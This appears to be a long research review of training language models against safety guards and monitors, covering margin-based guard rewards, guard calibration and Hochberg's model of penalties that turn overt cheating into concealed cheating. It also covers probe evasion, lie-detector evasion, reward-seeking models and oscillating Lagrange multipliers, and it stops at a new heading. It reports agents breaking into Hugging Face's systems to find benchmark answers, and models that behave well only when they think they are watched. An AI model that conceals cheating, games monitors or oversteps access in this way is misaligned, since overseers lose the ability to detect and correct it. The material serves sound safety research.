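| Model | Untrained | Trained on helpfulness | Helpfulness and margin | Margin alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13 / 0.27 | 2.38 / 0.15 | 2.26 / 0.17 | 1.40 / 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 / 0.19 | 2.76 / 0.03 | 2.75 / 0.04 | 2.75 / 0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63 / 0.07 | 2.65 / 0.11 | 2.66 / 0.04 | 2.67 / 0.01 |
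| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77 / 0.14 | 2.79 / 0.05 | 2.71 / 0.03 | 2.80 / 0.05 |

Training with the full reward made all four models less harmful, and every reduction was statistically significant. Helpfulness rose significantly for Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma. The small gain for Qwen2.5-7B and the small loss for Qwen2.5-14B were not significant.

Most of this improvement doesn't seem to come from the margin term, though. Training on helpfulness alone reduced the harmfulness of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.19 to 0.03, and adding the margin term made no measurable difference. For the smallest and largest models, adding the term significantly reduced helpfulness. Only Gemma clearly benefited, with harmfulness of 0.04 with the term and 0.11 without it.

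The last column is better evidence for the method, because the three larger models became much less harmful and lost no helpfulness even though they were trained without a helpfulness score. For them, distance from the guard's threshold was as good a training signal as a dedicated helpfulness model.

That result is fragile, however. When Ball and Haupt replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, harmfulness still fell for all four models trained on the margin alone, but helpfulness now fell for every model except the largest. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, its harmfulness did not fall significantly (0.19 to 0.16).

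The averages also depend on the mix of prompts. With the full reward, the three larger models became slightly more helpful on ordinary instructions and 0.18 to 0.33 points less helpful on harmful questions. Each test had one prompt and one answer, so the experiments don't show whether a model with larger margins would clash less often with its guard over a long session.

### Where the method failed

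The smallest model ended up refusing almost everything when it was trained on the margin alone, but adding the helpfulness term prevented this. Without that term, its helpfulness score on ordinary instructions fell from 3.14 to 1.24, where 1 means an outright refusal. Ball and Haupt attribute the refusals to the model's limited capacity. A refusal earns nearly the full margin reward on any prompt, so it is an easy solution for a model that can't find a better one.

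The larger models may have avoided learning to refuse partly because their training included ordinary instructions. A normal answer to a harmless request is already far from the classifier's threshold, so refusing earns no extra reward. Qwen3-4B, which learned to refuse when rewarded only for passing the classifier, was trained entirely on harmful prompts.

A second failure came from an attempt to improve the reward by having a guard classify the prompt first:

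R″(x, y) = sgn(t_p(x) − 0.5) · (t(x, y) − 0.5).

Here t_p is the prompt's own score, and sgn is 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. This reward is higher for safe answers when the prompt is harmless, but when the prompt is harmful it is higher for answers that are as blatantly unsafe as possible, so that the guard will catch them.

The guard did block more answers. For Qwen2.5-14B, the number rose from 33 to 305. But the model now refused less often, and the guard missed some of its harmful answers, including one with tips for cheating in a maths exam. Harmfulness rose from 0.14 to 0.27 for this model and also increased for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma. Helpfulness fell by 0.22 to 0.25 points across all four models. These models had learned to rely on the guard for safety, much as the drone policy relied on its filter for part of the flying.

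The original reward allows the same strategy, since it gives a blatantly harmful answer the same score as an equally clear refusal. The models probably didn't learn this strategy because they already gave safe answers to most prompts before training, and the easiest way to increase the margin was to make those answers even safer.

Weaker guards caused a third problem. Ball and Haupt trained Qwen2.5-7B on the margin alone with two smaller guards. Helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10 with ShieldGemma (2 billion parameters) and from 3.02 to 2.71 with Granite Guardian (125 million). Harmfulness also fell, to 0.11 and 0.14, but remained above the 0.03 that the same model reached with Llama Guard 2. Helpfulness may have fallen because a weak guard scores many harmless answers near its threshold, so the model has to give up useful answers to move away from it.

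### Confident errors

The margin term rewards the guard's confidence whether or not the guard is right. A harmful answer that scores 0.02 receives 0.48, almost the maximum. In the worked example, suppose the guard scores one kind of answer at 0.1 although 60 percent of such answers are harmful. Passing them is worth 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8, which is less than the −0.5 at the threshold, so moving answers from a score of 0.5 to this kind would make the system worse.

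Ball and Haupt accept this objection. They write that if the score tracks harm poorly, there is no reason to expect their method to help, and a model might produce more of the harms that its guard confidently misjudges. To detect such cases, they used a strong separate judge. It also measured less harm overall, so confident errors probably didn't dominate in these tests. Longer training would give a model more opportunity to find them.

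Guards do make such errors. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guards for calibration error, the average gap between a guard's confidence and its accuracy. For Llama Guard 2, the guard in the main Boundary Guidance experiments, the gap averaged 23.2 percentage points when classifying answers. It varied from 5.8 to 39.4 points depending on which language model wrote the answers. Training changes the model that writes the answers, so a guard's calibration before training may not hold afterwards.

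Choosing a more accurate guard doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard was among the strongest classifiers, but it made wrong decisions with over 90 percent confidence substantially more often than LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own guard. A guard can also be so confident that its margins contain almost no information. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard that reasons before it answers, and 99.8 percent of its scores are practically 0 or 1. With this guard, nearly every answer would earn the same margin reward of 0.5, so the model would learn almost nothing from that term.

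Developers can't find a checker's confident errors by inspecting the training records. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves this by comparing two imaginary training runs with the same fixed checker, starting model and random choices. In one run, every answer the checker accepts is good, while in the other, some accepted answers exploit its mistakes. The checker gives the same rewards in both runs, so the model makes the same updates and writes the same next answers, and the records are identical at every step. An alarm based only on those records must therefore give the same result in both runs, which is wrong for one of them. Detecting the difference requires outside information, such as an independent judge.

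A model can also learn to avoid harmless text that a classifier wrongly flags. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) removed web pages with high toxicity scores from a model's training data and screened its output with a second classifier. With the strictest settings, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 0.44 to 0.01 on non-toxic prompts. Human raters often disagreed with the high scores that remained, and the model had become worse at writing about marginalised groups, even when the text was positive. This method filters data and output instead of rewarding the model, but a reward from the same classifiers would presumably favour the same omissions.

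### Other ways to train for a known filter

A model can learn to pass a filter without moving towards or away from the filter's threshold. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) trains a model to match the answers that would remain after filtering the original model's output. When the trained model is used, the system discards any answer that still fails and draws another.

In the earlier example with three answers, the target would be 50 percent each for the answers at 0.1 and 0.45. This preserves the variety of the original model's acceptable answers, including the borderline ones that Boundary Guidance is designed to avoid.

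*Safety for Whom?* (2026) defines a model's own refusal boundary through pairs of prompts on the same topic, one harmful and one benign, that differ only in what the user wants to do. The method steers the model into refusing the harmful prompts, uses a guard to check those refusals, and trains the model on the ones the guard accepts. On benign prompts, it keeps the model close to a frozen copy of the original. The reward does not include distance from the guard's threshold.

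As of early December 2026, no independent replication of Boundary Guidance appears to have been published. Ball and Haupt also leave open what happens when a model is trained with one guard and then deployed with another. This matters because developers update their guards, and an answer far from the old guard's threshold may be close to the new one's.

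## Does penalising detected misbehaviour stop it or hide it?

When developers use a fixed monitor to penalise misbehaviour during training, the model tends to settle into a steady pattern instead of oscillating. It may become honest or keep misbehaving in ways the monitor misses. The monitor raises fewer flags in both cases, which is why OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* calls the disappearance of visibly bad behaviour ambiguous.

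Baker and colleagues gave an early example in *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (March 2025). They trained a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, and penalised it whenever a second model read that thinking and caught it cheating on coding tasks. According to Hochberg's *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026), limited training made the model more capable and better aligned, but after prolonged training it still cheated and no longer revealed its intent.

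### Hochberg's model

Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist, treats a penalty as a form of selection. In his mathematical model, an agent trains on many tasks, and a share q of them have no honest solution. On each task the agent does one of four things:

- **Work honestly.** This earns 1 on a solvable task, at a cost e. On an unsolvable task the agent gives up, which earns and costs nothing.
- **Cheat overtly**, at a cost k.
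- **Cheat in a concealed way**, at a cost k plus a further cost c.
- **Report that the task has no solution.** This earns nothing unless the developer pays for it.

The monitor detects overt cheating with probability d_O and concealed cheating with a lower probability d_K. "Concealed" means only that the monitor catches it less often, so it need not involve any intention to hide. At first all cheating earns the full reward of 1. The developer then withholds the reward whenever the monitor detects cheating, and the average payoffs become

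u_O = 1 − d_O − k for overt cheating, and u_K = 1 − d_K − c − k for concealed cheating.

Training makes an action more frequent if it pays more than the agent's average. Hochberg describes this with the replicator equation from evolutionary theory:

dy_a/dt = sλ · y_a · (u_a − ū).

Here y_a is how often the agent takes action a on a given kind of task, u_a is that action's payoff, ū is the average payoff, s is the speed of learning, and λ is the share of all tasks of this kind. For unsolvable tasks that the agent can recognise, λ = q.

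On those tasks, concealed cheating is more rewarding than overt cheating if the penalty it avoids, d_O − d_K, is larger than c, the reward lost by concealing it. In that case, the penalty ends cheating only if d_K > 1 − c − k, which makes concealed cheating less rewarding than giving up.

### A monitor that catches 90 percent

Suppose the monitor detects 90 percent of overt cheating and 30 percent of concealed cheating, and c and k are both 0.05. On an unsolvable task, the expected net reward is 1 − 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.05 for overt cheating, 1 − 0.3 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.60 for concealed cheating, and 0 for giving up, so concealed cheating is by far the most rewarding option.

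In this example, concealed cheating would earn a higher reward than giving up unless the monitor caught more than 90 percent of it. Even then, cheating wouldn't end, because overt cheating would still earn a reward of 0.05. The monitor would also have to catch more than 95 percent of overt cheating.

The switch takes time. If the agent starts with 100 overt cheats for every concealed one and sq = 0.01, concealed cheating becomes the more common after

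τ = ln(100) / (0.01 × 0.55) ≈ 837 time units.

Starting from 10,000 to 1 would only double the wait. If the agent cheats on every unsolvable task throughout, the monitor flags about 89 percent of those tasks at the start and 30 percent at the end, so flags fall by two thirds while the amount of cheating stays the same.

Part of the overall fall in flags can, however, come from a real drop in cheating. If honest work takes 0.1 off the reward for solving a task, it yields 0.90 on a task that the agent knows it can solve, so the penalty restores honest work on such tasks. If the task has a probability w of being unsolvable, the expected reward for honest work is 0.9(1 − w), which is less than the 0.60 for concealed cheating when w exceeds one third. The agent therefore also conceals cheating on some solvable tasks that it doubts it can solve.

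This system can't oscillate while the monitor stays fixed. The payoffs are constant, so the ratio between any two actions' probabilities always moves in the same direction. An action can become more common and later less common, but only once. In some of Hochberg's simulations, the agent couldn't tell which tasks were solvable, and it became honest on every task before concealed cheating took over. The missing condition for chattering is a return to the point where the push resumes. The agent moves to a kind of cheating that is still rewarded, and no later correction sends it back. This argument no longer applies if a developer retrains the monitor, because that changes the payoffs.

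The replicator equation probably makes rare concealment spread too quickly. When Hochberg replaced it with a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning, the median time before concealed cheating took off was 250 updates if it started at 1 percent of actions, 1,950 at 0.3 percent, and 18,450 at 0.1 percent. In 7 of the 20 runs at 0.1 percent, it had not taken off after 20,000 updates. A penalty might therefore seem to work for an entire training run.

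Hochberg proposes using a second monitor to tell whether cheating has stopped or is being concealed. Developers never use this monitor for training or for choosing between versions of the model. If the agent conceals cheating on 20 percent of all tasks, and the second monitor catches 60 percent of concealed cheating while the first catches 30 percent, the second flags 12 percent of tasks and the first flags 6 percent. If cheating has stopped, neither flags anything. This assumes that the monitors are equally good at detecting overt cheating and never flag honest work.

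### Penalise, repair, or pay for honest reports

Hochberg compares three responses to cheating. Patch A is the penalty. Patch B removes the reward for all cheating, detected or not, for example by repairing the flawed test that made cheating possible. Patch C keeps the penalty and also pays the agent for reporting that a task has no solution. With the same figures as before and a payment of 0.8 per report, the payoffs on a task that the agent knows to be unsolvable are:

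| Action | Before any patch | A: penalty | B: no reward for cheating | C: penalty and paid reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheat overtly | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cheat in a concealed way | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| Report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

Only patch B makes cheating worthless without depending on detection. It works slowly when cheating takes little effort. In this example, the ratio of overt cheating to giving up takes about 1,386 time units to halve. Developers also have to find a flaw before they can repair it, and if they find flaws through the monitor, the ones it misses remain.

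Another option is to subtract an extra penalty from the agent's reward for each detected cheat. Concealed cheating then earns less than giving up once the penalty exceeds twice the normal reward (0.60/0.3 = 2). False alarms raise that threshold, and if the monitor flags honest work as often as concealed cheating, no penalty is large enough. The extra penalty also increases the advantage of concealed over overt cheating.

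Patch C needs some checking, because an agent that gets a reward of 0.8 for any report will report tasks that it could have solved. With no checks, it does so whenever it sees more than a one in nine chance that a task is unsolvable. If the developer checks 37.5 percent of reports and gives no reward for false ones, the agent works honestly when that chance is below one third and reports when it is above, and concealed cheating is never the best choice. More checking can make things worse, because it lowers the expected reward for an uncertain report. At 60 percent, concealed cheating becomes the best choice again when the chance is between 33 and 58 percent. The right share of reports to check depends on how much concealed cheating the monitor misses, which the developer can't learn from the monitor's flags.

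The order in which the measures are introduced also matters. Hochberg trained a single network on all tasks and introduced the penalty and the reward for reporting together. In 50 of 100 runs, the network was still cheating covertly on unsolvable tasks at the end. When the reward was in place before the penalty, 98 of 100 runs ended with honest reports. Introducing them together probably worked less well because most tasks were solvable, and the network learned from these that reporting earned little reward before it had learned to report on the unsolvable ones.

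In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and searched for the answers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these apparently impossible tasks made up 93 percent of those that the agents discussed on their message board. Hochberg points out that the incident doesn't show that training had selected for concealment. OpenAI is now expanding its graders to reward models for identifying broken tasks, much as in patch C. It also leaves rewards unchanged for training samples that its misalignment monitors flag, because a penalty might teach concealment.

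### What 266 training runs show

Hochberg also reanalysed 266 published training runs from *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026). That study rewarded two language models, with 8 and 12 billion parameters, for passing a visible coding test while withholding further tests. It penalised them according to a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, here for signs of deception. Hochberg measured the gap between the share of answers that passed the visible test and the share that passed all the tests. A large gap suggests cheating but doesn't prove it, since an answer with an honest mistake can also pass one test and fail another.

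A low probe score was poor evidence of good behaviour, even with a second check. In 119 of the runs, the probe gave the trained model an average score of 0.1 or less, but 75 of these runs had a gap of more than 10 percentage points. Hochberg then applied the same probe to the original, frozen model as it read the trained model's answers. This raised the score above 0.1 in 52 of the 119 runs, including 42 of the 75 with large gaps. Of the 67 runs that passed both checks, 33 still had gaps above 10 points and 19 had gaps above 30.

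The runs don't show that penalties cause concealment, though. Gaps above 30 points occurred in 72 percent of runs without a penalty for detected misbehaviour, and in 53, 34 and 14 percent of runs at penalty weights of 1, 3 and 10. All 33 large gaps that remained after both checks came from runs with only a weak constraint on departing from the original model. The original study had already concluded that a strong enough constraint and penalty together produce honest models.

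These results have other limits. The penalties applied throughout training, whereas Hochberg's model concerns a patch that developers add after discovering a problem. The data don't measure the costs or beliefs in that model, so they can't test its two conditions. The cutoff of 0.1 is also arbitrary, and for some probes it excluded the most strongly regularised runs, which had small gaps.

### When training against a monitor produces honesty

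Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, produced both outcomes in the same experiment. They trained a lie detector on a small part of a dataset of 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive answers and used it to help label the rest. They scored an undetected lie at 2, a truthful answer at 1, and a detected lie at −1.

If the detector catches a share t of lies, an average lie is worth 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t, which is less than the 1 that a truthful answer is worth whenever t is above one third. Yet models that learned from their own attempts lied in more than 85 percent of answers when the detector's hit rate was below about 70 percent. This could benefit them only because the detector caught far fewer of the lies they had learned to tell than its hit rate suggested. In Hochberg's terms, a hit rate measured before training is closer to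 d_O than to d_K, but d_K determines the outcome.

A model trained with a penalty from a detector that caught 95 percent of lies lied in 8 percent of its answers, while one trained with a detector that caught 57 percent lied in 93 percent. Nearly all of the second model's answers scored below the detector's threshold, but many scored well above truthful answers. These had gathered near the boundary on the passing side, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them.

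The penalty for departing from the original model, which was already fairly honest, also made a large difference. At a hit rate of about 70 percent, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, whereas a weak one led to about 90 percent undetected lies. Models that learned only from a fixed set of answers, without trying out their own, also lied less than 25 percent of the time at realistic hit rates, because they had little opportunity to discover what the detector missed. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates the principle with a simulation in which a trait that correlates with reward spreads during training only if at least one available action displays it.

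Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a loophole that let the model pass without solving them (*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*). Without a monitor, all ten runs learned to use the loophole. Most runs still did when a monitor, either a probe or a second language model, triggered a penalty.

Artificial monitors whose errors were random did as well or better, even at 70 or 90 percent accuracy, because a model can't learn to exploit random errors. The arithmetic resembles Hochberg's. Passing the tests earned 3 points, working code added 0.5, and a flag subtracted 3. Against a 90 percent accurate monitor, using the loophole earned 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8 on average, while an honest attempt with a 35 percent chance of success earned 1.05 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.25. Against the same monitor, the loophole earns more on average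 on any problem the model has less than a 20 percent chance of solving.

On an easier set of problems, 60 percent of unmonitored runs used the loophole, compared with 100 percent on the standard set. This is consistent with Hochberg's prediction that cheating persists where the agent doubts it can succeed, but it doesn't test the prediction because these runs had no monitor.

Wong and colleagues also found that weak penalties didn't stop the cheating. Stronger ones reduced it, but when a probe was the detector, they also tended to change the model's internal activations in ways that lowered the probe's score. At the strongest setting, 40 percent of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers. Dropping flagged answers from training, instead of penalising them, prevented the internal changes, but models could still cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start.

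Several language models used as monitors judged answers about equally well at first, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy as training went on. Evasion learned against one monitor also worked against others. In three runs where the accuracy of the monitor used in training had fallen by 43 percent, the accuracy of three monitors not used in training fell by 30 to 34 percent. Hochberg's check would be much weaker in such a case because it relies on a second monitor to catch what the first one misses.

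A better-designed monitor could still work. In a task where the model invented facts to make biographies more detailed, a simple judge gave no protection. Combining a more capable judge, a lower threshold and easier tasks cut the rate of invention by 86 percentage points, while an improved probe cut it by only 9. These results come from one small model, and a larger one might find more ways around a monitor.

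Concealment may also be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) started with a model that had trained under pressure from a monitor and often hid its failures in its written reasoning. Further training, designed to make the reasoning more informative, made a fixed monitor more useful again. It also produced genuine solutions 48.6 percent of the time, the highest rate among the methods compared.

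### Reward-seeking

A model can also behave well because it expects to be checked. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader can be a scoring program in training or a monitor in deployment. As long as the grader rewards what developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave alike.

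To separate them, Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise.

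The tested models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. The gap also widened over training in a second test, where the model could falsify reports.

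Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen this tendency. In a test of coding style, the grader's supposed preference shifted the behaviour of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, by 33 percentage points on average. The shift was 86 points in a version that had learned to cheat on tests. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single training run, mostly on short coding tasks, and the invented documents may have changed more than the models' beliefs about graders. Still, the late o3 version shows how a model could seem honest under a monitor without having become honest in general. OpenAI warns that if good behaviour depends mainly on a belief about monitoring, it will appear only where the model believes it is being monitored. Such a model might misbehave in deployment if it wrongly concluded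 that it was unmonitored.

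## Do a policy and a guard that adapts to it settle or cycle?

In Hochberg's model, an agent facing a fixed monitor can't cycle, because the payoffs never change. A guard that adapts changes the payoffs, so cycling becomes possible. If the guard's penalty grows while the policy misbehaves and shrinks once it behaves, each change in the policy changes the guard, which then changes the policy again. In the simplest case the two cycle forever, though small changes to the training rule can make them settle.

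The best-studied example is constrained reinforcement learning. The policy maximises reward while keeping an average cost, such as collisions per run, below a limit. The training algorithm multiplies the cost by an adjustable weight, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, and subtracts the result from the reward. It raises the multiplier while the cost is above the limit and lowers it otherwise, but never below zero.

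### The cycle in its simplest form

Let a be the riskiness of the policy, d the limit, and m the multiplier. Reward pushes a up at rate 1, the penalty pushes it down at rate m, and the multiplier adds up the excess:

da/dt = 1 − m and dm/dt = a − d.

Nothing changes when a = d and m = 1. Anywhere else, differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

d²a/dt² = −(a − d),

which also describes a weight on a spring without friction. It swings forever with a period of 2π, or about 6.28 time units.

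Suppose training starts with the policy at its limit and the multiplier at zero. One cycle runs as follows:

1. The penalty is weaker than the reward, so a climbs to d + 1. By then m has reached 1.
2. The policy turns back. It is still above the limit, so m keeps growing and reaches 2 just as a returns to d.
3. The penalty is now twice as strong as the reward, and it pushes a down to d − 1 while m falls back to 1.
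4. The reward is stronger again. When a gets back to d, m is zero and the cycle restarts.

Averaged over the cycle, the policy meets its limit exactly, but it is above that limit half the time. Developers deploy the model from a single point in training, usually the end, so a good average doesn't protect users.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, attributed the oscillation to integral control, in which the correction depends on the sum of past errors. That sum is largest just as the error ends, so the multiplier lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle. They found this lag in the training curves of a simulated four-legged robot, whose cost and multiplier oscillated throughout training.

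### Adding friction

Their remedy is the PID controller, a standard device in industry. Its output has three parts:

m = K_P · (present excess) + K_I · (sum of past excesses) + K_D · (recent rise in cost),

with m again kept at or above zero. The K's are strengths that the designer chooses, and the ordinary multiplier rule uses only the middle part. Here the controller acts during training, although researchers have also applied PID control to a model's activations while it writes.

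In the example, a proportional part of strength 1 adds a − d to the multiplier, and the equation becomes

d²a/dt² + da/dt + (a − d) = 0.

The new middle term acts as friction. Engineers measure friction by the *damping ratio*, which is 0 for a system that swings forever and 1 for a system with just enough friction to return without swinging past its target. Here it is half the proportional strength, or 0.5. From the same starting point, *a* now peaks 0.55 above the limit instead of 1, dips 0.09 below it, and soon settles. At strength 2 the dip disappears, but *a* still rises 0.37 above the limit at first because the penalty builds up from zero.

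Real training problems often have some damping of their own. Stooke and colleagues, building on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, show that it comes from the curvature of the reward and the cost. If extra risk brings less and less extra reward, the push towards the limit weakens and the cycle dies out. The example has no damping because its reward and cost are linear. In Stooke and colleagues' general equation, the proportional part adds a term that never reduces the damping.

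They tested the controller in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots earn reward for reaching goals and incur a cost for touching hazards. With the ordinary rule, the cost overshot its limit or oscillated, and settled slowly, in most of the environments. To compare runs, they added up the cost above the limit throughout training. In the four environments they compared this way, the proportional part reduced the total at every multiplier learning rate below 0.1.

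Making the multiplier learn faster, without the proportional part, also reduced the oscillation, as the example predicts. In the example, a multiplier that learns 100 times as fast shortens the cycle and cuts the overshoot to a tenth, but the multiplier still swings between 0 and 2. In the robot experiments, a multiplier that learned very fast jumped between extremes, and the robot earned less reward. The proportional part kept the multiplier fairly steady, which let the robot learn its task at every update.

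The derivative part responds to a rise in cost before it reaches the limit. Stooke and colleagues let it respond only to increases, so it never hinders a fall in cost. The derivative part removed the remaining overshoot in one task, but they had to smooth its input and compare costs 15 updates apart because single estimates were too noisy.

### Why simultaneous updates spiral outward

Training moves in steps, and a step can add energy to the cycle. Let x = a − d and y = m − 1, and update both at once with step size h:

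x′ = x − hy and y′ = y + hx.

Squaring and adding gives x′² + y′² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²). Each step follows the tangent of the circle, so it ends slightly further out. A smaller step slows this growth but doesn't stop it. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) derive the same growth for a broader class of problems in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*.

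Updating the multiplier first, then using its new value to update the policy, keeps the swings bounded but doesn't shrink them. Li and colleagues propose an *optimistic* update, which replaces the latest measured excess g_t with 2g_t − g_{t−1}, a guess at the next excess. For example, if the excess has fallen from 5 to 3, the update uses 1.

For the example with h = 0.1, the swings change as follows:

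| Update rule | Change per step | Size after 63 steps, about one undamped cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | +0.5% | 1.37 |
| Multiplier first | none | 1.00 |
| Multiplier first, optimistic | −0.5% | 0.73 |
| Multiplier first, proportional part of strength 1 | −5.1% | 0.04 |

These figures ignore the multiplier's floor at zero. Once the multiplier reaches that floor, it stays there until the policy exceeds its limit again, so the outward spiral eventually stops growing and becomes a permanent cycle.

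The optimistic rule is a special case of the proportional one. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is equivalent to a controller whose proportional and integral parts have equal strength. In the example, its proportional strength is therefore only 0.1, which is why it damps the oscillation so weakly.

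They also explain why momentum, a common way to speed up training, makes the cycle worse. Ordinary momentum is equivalent to a negative proportional term, so it removes damping. It raises the multiplier more when the policy is improving and less when the policy is getting worse.

In one of their tests, each layer of an image classifier could use at most 30 percent of its weights. With the ordinary multiplier rule, the layers ended between 5 and 28 percentage points below that limit, which wasted capacity. With a proportional part added to the rule, they ended between 1.7 points below the limit and 0.1 points above it, and test accuracy rose from 84.1 to 86.2 percent.

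The proportional part also amplifies noise, much as a steep ramp does. In a fairness task, it made the multipliers unstable until Sohrabi and colleagues smoothed the measurements heavily. Enforcing several limits at once is harder still. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID multipliers on a policy with several coupled constraints, and the policy followed the limits stably only within a narrow range of settings.

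*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that oscillation gets worse when a neural network supplies a separate multiplier for each situation, because one update to the network can change many of them. Its remedy adds a penalty on the violation itself. According to the analysis by Stooke and colleagues, such a penalty damps oscillation much as a proportional term does.

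### Multipliers in language-model alignment

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the multiplier to language models. One model scores answers for helpfulness and another, the cost model, scores them for harm. Training maximises average helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. After each policy update, the algorithm adjusts the multiplier using a moving average of the cost model's scores. The averaging reduces noise but adds lag, which tends to weaken the damping.

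Three rounds of training reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's harmful responses on the test prompts from 53.08 to 2.45 percent and also made the model more helpful. In the first round, the adaptive multiplier balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any of seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. An adaptive penalty can therefore work well, and nothing in these results suggests a damaging cycle.

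*RedRFT* (2025) trains a model to write attacks on other models, using a multiplier to keep the attacks from turning into gibberish. A badly chosen learning rate caused "severe oscillation" in the multiplier and made training unstable.

Li and colleagues tested their optimistic update on a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, the kind of model that Dai and colleagues had started from. The ordinary method ended with worse safety, while the optimistic one met the limit and kept a competitive reward. But they had deliberately chosen large steps to make the ordinary method unstable. Their multiplier step was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in Safe RLHF, and their policy learning rate was about five times as high. The test shows that the optimistic update helps when training is unstable, but gives little evidence of how often ordinary alignment runs are unstable. The reward and cost models used in training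 also scored the final answers, so the comparison lacks an independent evaluation.

Their proof has a similar gap. If the algorithm can choose the probability of every answer directly, the final policy converges to the best one that meets the limit. Training a real language model can only adjust its weights, and in that case the policy is only guaranteed to converge to a neighbourhood of the best one. The size of that neighbourhood depends on the estimation errors.

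### Trading a slow cycle for chattering

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, remove the multiplier's updates altogether. Their penalty has a fixed weight λ and applies only while the average cost exceeds the limit:

maximise (average reward) − λ · max(0, average cost − limit).

A proof shows that the best policy for this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. Human evaluators preferred the resulting model in about 60 percent of comparisons. The limit applies to the average answer, so an individual answer can still be harmful.

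A fixed weight can't produce the multiplier's cycle because it doesn't depend on past violations, but it does act like the on-off guard in sliding-mode control. In the example with λ = 3, a rises at speed 1 below the limit and falls at speed 2 above it. With a step of 0.1, a keeps crossing the limit and, after first reaching it, never goes more than 0.1 above or 0.2 below. This repeated crossing is chattering, though the noise in real training may hide it.

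Reducing the step to 0.01 makes the hops ten times smaller, but the multiplier's cycle still overshoots by 1, even in continuous time. Chattering needs an abrupt correction together with delay, noise or discrete steps. The multiplier cycles even though its correction is smooth, because its accumulated sum introduces enough lag.

The two faults therefore need different remedies. Damping removes the slow cycle. Hysteresis or a dwell time should make that cycle worse, because either would delay relaxing a penalty that already lasts too long. A guard that chatters at run time can switch many times within one session, whereas the multiplier's cycle takes many training updates, and users see only the phase at which training stopped.

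Sliding-mode control can also set the multiplier directly. *Robust Constrained Optimization via Sliding Mode Control* splits the multiplier into a part that cancels the reward's push and a part that switches sign at the limit. In the example, the first part is always 1, so the policy reaches its limit at a steady speed and stays there. In discrete steps the policy chatters, and a boundary layer again stops this but leaves a small permanent error.

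Hoteit, Centorrino and colleagues (2026) use a different sliding surface in *Inequality-Constrained Optimization via Sliding Mode Control*. Their controller drives the multiplier towards a value inversely proportional to the remaining margin, m = ε²/(2(d − a)), where ε is a small number the designer chooses. In the example, the policy then slows as it approaches the limit and stops ε²/2 short of it, where m = 1. It can't cycle once it is on this surface, because the multiplier no longer depends on past violations. They tested the method on optimisation problems such as training a small classifier and completing images, where gradients are far easier to compute than in language-model alignment.

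A safety filter can also be applied to training updates. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) limits the chance of an unsafe answer and changes each update only as much as needed to keep the model's weights inside the permitted set. Like the robot approaching the wall, a policy that starts below its limit would slow down as it got closer and never cross it. In practice, the filter must estimate the chance of an unsafe answer from samples, and errors in that estimate could still let the policy exceed the limit.

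*Optimization via First-Order Switching Methods* (2025) instead applies a ramp to training. An ordinary switching method improves the objective when the limit is met and reduces the violation when it isn't. The softer version blends the two directions near the boundary. Its convergence proof covers convex problems, which have no misleading local optima, but training a large language model isn't convex.

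### Training attackers and defenders together

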